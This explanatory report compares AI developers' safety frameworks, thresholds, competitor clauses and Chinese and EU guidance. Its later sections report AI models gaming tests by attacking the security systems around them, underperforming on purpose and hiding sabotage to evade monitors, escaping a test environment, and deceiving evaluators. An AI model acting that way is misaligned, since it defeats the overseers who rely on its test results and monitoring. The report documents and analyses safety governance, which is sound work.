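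RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of model weights on a five-level scale. Level 4 is meant to stop most standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations. Anthropic thinks developers will probably need this level once models can help make new weapons or automate research, but it does not promise to reach it by then. In the other two cases, known weapons and misaligned systems, it expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the recommendations it makes for the industry.

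The gap is widest for automated research. Anthropic recommends that developers restrict even their own chief executives, so that nobody inside the company can use an unrestricted model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. That would help detect a rogue executive but might not stop one.

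Two new kinds of document replaced the old fixed requirements. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of matching the combined success of all its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027. In October it reported that it had met the goal, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It then removed the goal from the roadmap. The October roadmap included a plan to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

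These goals are much more specific than most of the policy, so outsiders can check whether Anthropic has met them. But Anthropic says they are not hard commitments. It will try not to weaken a goal just because it has missed it, but missing one would not stop a release.

The other new document, the Risk Report, comes out every three to six months. It covers Anthropic's public models and the riskier ones the company uses internally. Anthropic uses it to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company also has to say so when it considers a model dangerous, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

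Anthropic now uses its safety levels mostly as a name for protections it already has. It no longer defines ASL-4 or ASL-5 in advance because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. Instead, it will describe the safety argument a developer should be able to make and which attackers that argument must cover. This avoids locking the company into outdated controls, but outsiders will find it harder to judge whether an argument is strong than to check whether a control exists.

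### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic gave up the unconditional pause because the total danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has not arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

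This argument is stronger for weapons than for misalignment. Someone who wants help with a weapon can go to whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so a pause by one careful company may prevent little. But a rival's carelessness does not make Anthropic's own models less likely to sabotage Anthropic's work. If two companies each run a model with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is about 2 per cent, and either company can roughly halve it by stopping. Anthropic could answer that its safety research also lowers its rivals' risk. That may be true, but the policy contains no estimate of how much of this research a pause would prevent.

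An Anthropic employee defended the rewrite in a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee expected the move away from hard commitments to upset people, but pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier editions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

So the old promise was never fully binding, but to continue openly past a threshold without the required safeguards, Anthropic would have had to publish a new policy and explain the change, as it eventually did. Now it can often continue without changing the policy.

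Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a more general defence of the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants to slow AI development but thinks stopping it is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He argues that Anthropic can make the whole industry safer through a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its good practices. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

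Amodei acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, but that a leader also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even the best practices on offer are "woefully inadequate". He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence its rivals from second place.

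The rewrite is also worrying if Amodei is right that competitors copy Anthropic's stronger practices because candidates and customers notice them. Those competitors may feel less pressure to promise a pause once Anthropic no longer does.

### What remains of the promise to stop

Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

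| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Its commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
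| A competitor with such a model, or about to have one, cannot make that argument | No commitment to delay |
| Too little evidence to tell | Use its best judgement |

Anthropic is therefore free to go ahead when a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when the danger is greatest. If a rival catches up during a delay meant to contain the risk, Anthropic's duty to delay also ends, even if the risk has not been contained. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it.

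A model that helped novices make biological weapons but fell short of the research threshold would trigger neither commitment to delay. The definition of that threshold is therefore very important, and Anthropic has revised it twice since February. The threshold now covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, as well as a doubling in the rate of AI progress.

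The July revision clarified that the doubling test requires progress to speed up overall. If a chip shortage halves the rate of progress and AI tools bring it back to its earlier level, the model has not crossed the threshold, even though progress is twice as fast as it would be without the tools. Anthropic requires a speed-up because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant rate doesn't indicate. But the threshold also determines when Anthropic's commitments to delay apply, and those might be useful before any runaway begins.

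### The other developers' duties

OpenAI still has duties that do not depend on automated research. It must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. If it couldn't supply safeguards during development, it would have to hold back development.

OpenAI said this meant that, for Astra, it had to guard against malicious users and against the model taking harmful actions unasked. The second danger also exists inside the company, and postponing the release would not have addressed it, so OpenAI also strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems.

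The company now wants some duties to begin even earlier. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company was still working on the rules, which would apply before anyone knew whether the model had crossed a threshold, so the duty would depend less on classifying the model correctly.

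Google DeepMind's main duties come before release. It must make a safety case for a model that reaches one of its critical levels, and judge the misalignment risk of a model that reaches its tracked level for stealth. To protect the weights of models at its critical levels, it recommends RAND's Security Level 2 or higher. Level 2 is meant to stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. It is far less demanding than Level 4, which Anthropic recommends to the industry for its most dangerous cases.

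Meta's 2025 framework contained the bluntest promise after Anthropic's: to stop developing a model that reached its critical level.

### Clauses about competitors

By requiring that a model "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, Meta had in effect built its competitors into the definition of its critical level. Other companies put them in separate clauses. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from GovAI, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared their risk with that of competitors' models:

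- Anthropic, in its 2023 policy, allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could also do so if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then press the US government to regulate.
- OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. It may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. It has to conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and announce the change.
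- Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed this in September but kept the option of lowering security for a model that could do little more than public models with weaker security.
- Microsoft compares a model's uplift with what existing tools provide, including open-weight models.
- Amazon compares uplift with other public research and existing tools, which might include other models.

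Anthropic and OpenAI defended their clauses by arguing that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if a similar model has none. Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable, but they also suspect that the developers wanted to avoid falling behind competitors, a motive none of the frameworks stated. OpenAI has since been more open about this motive. On 30 November 2026 it cited the competitive disadvantage from its own September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It wants every leading developer to show that its safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, so that none loses its position by being cautious.

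The comparison is unusual outside AI. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. European transport rules also use a relative standard, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A company using one of the AI clauses would instead compare itself with a rival whose safeguards are worse.

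To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise total risk. Each is difficult to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed Anthropic's own threshold, and it knows far less about a rival's model. Published test results may exaggerate a model's abilities or come from methods that aren't comparable. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, so a rival may look less protected than it is. Williams and colleagues note that the frameworks do not explain how companies would carry out any of these steps.

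#### How safeguards could slip

The erosion that Williams and colleagues fear could begin with one company. In an invented example, developers A, B and C each receive 1,000 dangerous requests a year and at first block 99 per cent of them. C then weakens its safeguards, perhaps to annoy fewer legitimate users. A and B respond by weakening theirs, though each stays stricter than C, as OpenAI's clause would require.

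| Step | Requests A answers | Requests B answers | Requests C answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three block 99% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| C drops to 90% | 10 | 10 | 100 | 120 |
| B drops to 92% | 10 | 80 | 100 | 190 |
| A drops to 93% | 70 | 80 | 100 | 250 |
| C returns to 99% | 70 | 80 | 10 | 160 |

A and B would say that dangerous users could have gone to C anyway. If they all did, C would receive all 3,000 requests and answer 300 of them, and the changes at A and B would make no difference. Their defence therefore depends on how readily dangerous users switch models. A determined terrorist might try every model, but someone who asks for something dangerous on impulse will probably use the one already open. Williams and colleagues argue similarly that accidents, such as bad medical advice, become more common as more people use a poorly protected model.

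The defence is even weaker once C repairs its safeguards. If A and B don't restore theirs, the total stays more than five times its starting level. Users who always find the weakest model would go to B, which would answer 240 of their 3,000 requests. A clause that lets companies lower their safeguards therefore needs a matching duty to raise them again.

The process could also start by mistake, if C's safeguards only looked weak from outside. It could happen gradually too. Each company might accept a small increase in risk that seems reasonable compared with its rivals, and the next company would then measure its own increase against that. OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than the other developer stops it from becoming the least careful company, but it could still end up only slightly more careful than the one that is.

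Anthropic's current policy handles this reasoning more carefully than its old one did. If Anthropic decides that the industry's models pose a high risk, and partly justifies going ahead by the risk its rivals pose, it must get wider approval and explain the comparison, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic may still use the argument to proceed, but it is harder to do so quietly.

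### Who decides, and who can overrule them

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group can advise against a release but cannot block it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a stronger position, because the officer shares the final decision with the chief executive. But the officer is an employee who also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it, so the arrangement depends heavily on one person's willingness to disagree with the chief executive.

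Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, unless it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. Without such a demand, Anthropic needs a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusions. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic does not yet have to wait for their comments before the board and the trust consider the report.

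Employees have more chance to object than outsiders do. At least 200 of them see each Risk Report in full, and any employee can report a suspected breach anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

Google DeepMind and Meta also leave these decisions to people inside the company. None of the four gives an outsider the power to stop a release under its framework.

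### The releases of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with restrictions that its Critical rating required. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and wider access for defenders was to follow. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other defences, including classifiers and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, were left to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

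OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not misbehave when no malicious user was directing it. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

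As a further safeguard, OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop a task automatically. But when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, so the decision to release it relied heavily on evidence that Astra would not normally try to evade the monitors.

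*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing power. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on access to Astra would also stop some agencies and businesses from using it to repair their own weaknesses (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

Google DeepMind did not say that Gemini 4 Argon had reached a critical level, the point at which its framework requires a safety case, but the company's monitoring platform for agents resembles OpenAI's.

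Anthropic's lower biological threshold committed it to the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 5.5, but it chose to add the three tiers of cyber access. An ordinary user who asked either Astra or Opus 5.5 for help with a cyberattack would have met similar obstacles. OpenAI would have to depart from its framework or use its competitor clause to remove its obstacles, while Anthropic could remove its own without departing from its framework.

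On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models. It had also delayed its next large training run. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company added a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on later ones. Amodei described the training delay as proactive rather than a response to a particular danger, so Anthropic seems to have used its general freedom to pause rather than acted under either of its written commitments to delay.

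Anthropic had gone public only eleven days earlier, which gave it a commercial reason to keep releasing models. Its shares rose on news of the pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), though one day's trading is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost.

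## Chinese frameworks: industry commitments, a laboratory's thresholds and government guidance

None of the twelve frameworks that METR compared came from a Chinese company, although Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI had promised one under the Seoul commitments. Chinese institutions have still written a lot about severe AI risks. An industry alliance has collected safety promises from companies, a research laboratory in Shanghai has proposed thresholds, and a government-backed committee has issued guidance every September since 2024. But no leading Chinese developer seems to have published a document that ties the developer's own releases to a threshold.

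### What the companies have promised and published

In December 2024 China's AI Industry Alliance, part of the think tank China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, released safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent also signed. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, the companies promised to set up safety and risk-management teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and support safety research.

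The Carnegie Endowment found these promises very similar to the Seoul commitments. Both ask companies to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses, and to be open about what the models can and can't do. According to Carnegie, the creators of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so the overlap is probably not a coincidence. But AGORA's summary of the Chinese text contains no equivalent of the Seoul promise to publish a framework, which produced most of the documents METR compared.

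In July 2025, seven months after signing, DeepSeek and other large companies disclosed how they had carried out the commitments. These disclosures are useful, but they can't be more specific than the commitments themselves. A company that promised rigorous testing can report that it tested without saying what result would have stopped the release. A newer text from the alliance calls for more assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests this may refer to catastrophic misuse, but the wording is vague, and it is unclear which companies, if any, have signed the text.

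Individual companies have published parts of what a framework would contain. DeepSeek described its reasoning model R1 in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) cites that paper for the point that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model is easy to jailbreak. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, covered DeepSeek's efforts to stop AI agents from gaming their tasks, a new safety department at ByteDance, and curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi models. DeepSeek's chief executive and a co-founder of Z.ai have both stressed safety evaluation in public, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre. Alibaba and MiniMax don't seem to have published anything specific about when they would hold a model back.

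Z.ai has gone furthest. In August 2026 it cited dual-use risks as its reason for releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. In November three of its staff helped Concordia AI write the open-weight framework that Tse and colleagues published, but the framework is guidance for developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to following it.

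A company without a public framework may still have an internal one. Z.ai decided that GLM-5.3 was dangerous enough to hold back, and later that the tests had gone well enough to publish the weights. It may have written criteria for both decisions, but it hasn't published them, so outsiders can't tell whether its next model will get the same treatment or whether commercial pressure changed the result. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes China's approach as relying on state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, so some of the evidence may go to officials instead of the public. That could give regulators a better view of Chinese developers than the public has, but it doesn't help researchers compare those developers with OpenAI or Anthropic.

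### The laboratory's red and yellow lines

The most detailed Chinese thresholds come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI. They published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as an example for developers to adopt, and version 2.0 in July 2026. The framework covers four kinds of risk: malicious misuse, loss of control over a model, accidents, and systemic risks from AI's wider effects on society.

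In the framework, a red line is an outcome that the laboratory and Concordia AI consider unacceptable, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model may be getting close to one. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and needs only standard measures. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and more oversight before its developer goes ahead. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release.

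For biology, one red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. The framework recommends testing for this with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which Anthropic also used to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Like OpenAI's automated tests, these measure knowledge more than success in a real laboratory, so a high score works better as a yellow-line warning than as proof that a model has crossed the red line.

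The red lines resemble Meta's outcomes more than OpenAI's capability levels. Analysts also have to consider more than the model when they decide how close it is to a red line. They look at three things together:

- The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including the field of use, the rules that apply and the oversight available.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself.
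- The enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. Analysts pay most attention to bottleneck capabilities, without which an attack would fail.

A model that can find and exploit software flaws without help poses a limited danger if a security firm runs it on an isolated network with staff watching. It poses a much greater danger as a public agent with internet access, because more people might misuse it and fewer could stop it. Under OpenAI's definitions, the model would have the same capability level in both cases, and only the safeguards would differ. The Shanghai method includes the difference in the assessment itself. This is more realistic, but the result is harder for an outsider to check, because analysts weigh the three factors by judgement, without a formula for combining them.

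#### What the tests found

Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the method to recent frontier models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It examined seven risk areas and found that no model crossed a red line. No model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research either, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion three months earlier. The Shanghai team, working from a similar list of dangers, measured persuasion, set a warning level for it and found that most models had reached that level. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong, since a yellow line is a warning and OpenAI's rule concerns deaths and economic damage.

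The findings on cyber offence are much less useful now because they describe the models of mid-2025. In February 2026 the laboratory published an update, Liu, Yu and colleagues' *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). According to AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, the update covers cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but not biological or chemical weapons.

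Concordia AI covers those weapons on a separate platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the platform monitors cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change of method may explain part of the rise.

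Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have published thresholds, but the companies that control China's leading models have not. American developers have a conflict of interest because they both test their own models and decide whether to release them. The two Chinese organisations have less of one when they test other companies' models, but they have no say over whether those models are released.

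### What changes when anyone can download the model

Chinese developers release many of their best models with open weights, so they can't apply several of the safeguards in American frameworks to those models. OpenAI can limit Astra's cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and Anthropic can give security professionals different tiers of access. A developer that has published a model's weights can't restrict access in these ways, see who is using the model, or withdraw it.

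Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework has this problem too. Its yellow-zone safeguards include identity checks on users, filters on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where customers deploy the model, none of which works once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues wrote their open-weight framework partly for this reason.

They recommend testing the most dangerous version of the model that someone else could make from its weights. Testers try to remove the model's safeguards, train it further on dangerous material and see what it can then do. Tse and colleagues describe four groups that might attempt this outside a test: ordinary users with published jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. Few people can retrain the largest models, because it takes money and expertise.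 But one professional team could remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

A dangerous capability should therefore count as crossing a threshold earlier in an open-weight model than in one behind an API. The three zones also work differently for open-weight models. A developer should publish the weights only if the risk would be acceptable even after someone tampered with the model. In the yellow zone, it should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving access to approved researchers or offering the model through an API while it considers publishing the weights. In the red zone, it should suspend the release.

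The evidence on safeguards supports this caution. A small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and an attacker can get the model to write them. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others recovered it by training the models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing hazardous material from the data before training works better. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist tampering much more and do just as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give such a model the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

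#### Resilience and marginal risk

Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor, how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, to the other three: the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. A country where DNA suppliers check their orders and hospitals have good cyber defences could tolerate a more capable model. A release crosses the threshold when the other three factors create more danger than society can absorb.

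This is a sensible way to think about risk, but it is hard to turn into a rule for publishing weights. People all over the world can download the weights, and a model that is safe enough for a country with strong defences may not be safe for one without them. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of the "receiving society" but don't say which country's resilience should set the threshold. If the threshold depends on the least prepared country, hardly any frontier model would pass, and if it depends on the developer's own country, other countries would bear much of the risk.

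They also want developers to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already get elsewhere. Models more capable than the closed frontier would get the most thorough checks, and models well below it lighter ones. Measuring marginal risk has the same weaknesses as the baselines that include existing models. Tse and colleagues acknowledge one of them, that small increases in risk add up, and recommend that developers periodically review whether the threshold has moved.

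#### Why loss of control is missing

Tse and colleagues do not list loss of control among the risks that open weights make worse, because they see no substantial evidence for including it, but they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Their release rule still partly covers it, since they adopt version 2.0's red lines, which include loss of control, and would suspend release of a model that crossed one.

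The omission is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. They observe that nobody can recall published weights, that further training can weaken a model's safety even when the person training it means no harm, and that the developer can't push a repair to every copy. Each of these would make a misaligned model harder to contain. OpenAI could stop serving Astra, while thousands of strangers might keep running copies of an open model. But open weights also let independent researchers examine a model's internal workings, which could help them find misalignment before it does damage. Both effects are plausible, and a lack of evidence about which is larger is a reason to study the question.

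#### Pressure for and against openness

Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the Chinese government is moving towards a three-tier policy on open weights. Developers would release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay within China. Open release has strategic value for China, which has less computing power than the United States, because it helps Chinese models spread and gives domestic chipmakers a model to optimise for.

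Chinese officials have so far let companies openly release DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes from this that they didn't consider the risk unacceptable. But the government may have had little information about that risk, so its allowing the releases is weak evidence that the models were safe. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported on an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind them in safety. Z.ai released the next version, GLM-5.3, more carefully.

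### The government's wider list

The AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the country's internet regulator. It covers AI in general, from chatbots to robots, so its scope is much wider than that of any of the American companies' documents.

Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a governing principle. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) interpreted it as a sign of growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary for the internet regulator's website, according to China Daily (2025). His commentary is also a sign that the laboratory's work is closely connected to the government's.

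TC260 replaced that version on 14 September 2026 with *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from using it, and secondary effects on society. TC260 warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that its development could exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. It also describes models that obtain permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. Its concerns about cyberattacks include agents that attack a system on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. OpenAI had to guard against a similar danger with Astra.

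Many of TC260's other entries have no counterpart in the American documents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, highlights illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security, cognitive warfare, "information cocoons" that people and algorithms build together, and damage to cultural diversity. TC260 also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off the supply of chips and software. A hospital or power company that depends on an AI system could be harmed if its supplier had to stop maintaining it, so this entry is more than a trade complaint. The risk is still very different from what American developers mean by catastrophe.

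TC260 sees safety problems in both open and closed models. People can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. A closed model's safeguards depend on rules that its developer sets alone and outsiders can hardly check. American companies tend to treat controlling access as part of the solution, so they have less reason to list their own secrecy as a risk.

| Subject | American developers | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | TC260 |
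|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and content | Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation; OpenAI and Anthropic have none | Red line for large-scale persuasion and manipulation | Illegal information, cognitive warfare, information cocoons |
| Loss of control | From research categories at OpenAI to a threshold at Anthropic | Red lines, but not treated as a risk that open weights increase | Governing principle since version 2.0 |
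| Open weights | Most safeguards assume that the developer controls access | Separate guidance with lower thresholds | Risks listed for both open and closed models |
| What decides the level of risk | Mostly the model's capabilities | Setting, threat source and capability together | Use, level of intelligence and scale |

TC260 grades risk on five levels, according to OhmyNews. The grade depends on how and how widely people use a system, so a model that makes decisions for millions of people could rank above a more capable one in a research laboratory. Most American frameworks would not cover the less capable model. But grading by use is a poor way to identify a dangerous model before deployment, which is when American developers run their most important tests.

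### Separate threat models or shared ones?

The social and political risks on TC260's list seem to come from a separate process. They reflect the Chinese government's priorities, and the entries on ideology and export controls could not have come from any of the American companies' frameworks. The parts about catastrophic risk have a different, partly documented history.

The yellow line is the clearest link to frameworks from outside China. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which set out the ideas behind Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety programme, presents it as complementing and extending existing frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published little more than a year earlier. The lab's version adds the deployment setting and keeps persuasion, but the basic design of tests that trigger stronger safeguards came from outside China.

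Chinese evaluators also use American benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. If these benchmarks fail to measure an important step in making a weapon, Chinese evaluators who rely on them will miss it just as American evaluators would.

Version 2.0's safeguards are indirect evidence. Identity checks and API filters suit companies that keep their weights private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A team that started from how Chinese companies release models would probably have begun with safeguards that still work after the weights are published, but Concordia AI added those only in a companion document. The team may have wanted to cover closed models first, so this is suggestive at most.

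The companion document also relies heavily on Western research. Tse and colleagues cite OpenAI's study of what its open-weight models could do after malicious training, Meta's current framework, the Frontier Model Forum, GovAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper co-wrote at least six of the papers they cite and commented on their draft. Even their discussion of resilience, which seems the most distinctive factor, cites a GovAI paper on how societies can adapt to advanced AI.

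Citations can exaggerate dependence. Much of the published research on open-weight safety is Western, and a careful team would cite it even if the idea was its own. Two teams can also reach the same conclusion from the same good evidence, though they would still share any mistakes in it. TC260 has a similar problem because it relies on industry reports for its account of models that resist shutdown or underperform on tests. One of its examples, a model that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve its score, resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026.

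Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, told reporters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. The documents fit his description well. The evidence suggests that the threat models for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are shared rather than independent, so the Chinese lists confirm those models less than their different origin would imply.

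The Chinese frameworks are most likely to offer independent insight where they differ from American ones. Persuasion is one such area, because Shanghai AI Laboratory kept testing for it after OpenAI had stopped tracking it. TC260's guidance on agents may be another. It recommends giving every agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, having a person approve its high-risk actions, and withdrawing its credentials when it is taken out of service. American developers also restrict and monitor agents, but their thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. TC260 starts from what an agent has permission to do, which could reveal dangers that a capability test misses, such as a mediocre model with too much access.

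## What the law has made uniform and what it has left different

The EU and California have turned parts of the voluntary frameworks into legal duties, and New York will do the same on 1 January 2027. TC260's framework, by contrast, is only guidance. The leading Western developers now list much the same dangers in the documents they write for regulators, but they still choose their own thresholds and safeguards.

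### The EU's four risks

The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code, with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They wrote that part for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

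A company that signs the Code must assess four dangers for each such model: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each one, it has to:

1. Write scenarios in which the model leads to the harm, then test the model.
2. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".
3. Define risk tiers that it can measure. They must refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not reached.
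4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or users get around the safeguards.
5. Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or restrict the model, then assess it again.

The company must then justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must explain why it accepts the risk, how large its safety margin is, and under what foreseeable conditions its justification would no longer hold. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe because monitors can read the model's chain of thought. It would have to record that this argument fails if the model learns to hide its reasoning, and revise the report if that happens.

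CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described this as a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. That is a fair description of the procedure, but the Code does not set the level of any tier. Two companies could set their biological tiers at very different levels and both comply, if they justified their choices. The AI Office sees the full frameworks and could question the laxer company, but the public sees summaries at most.

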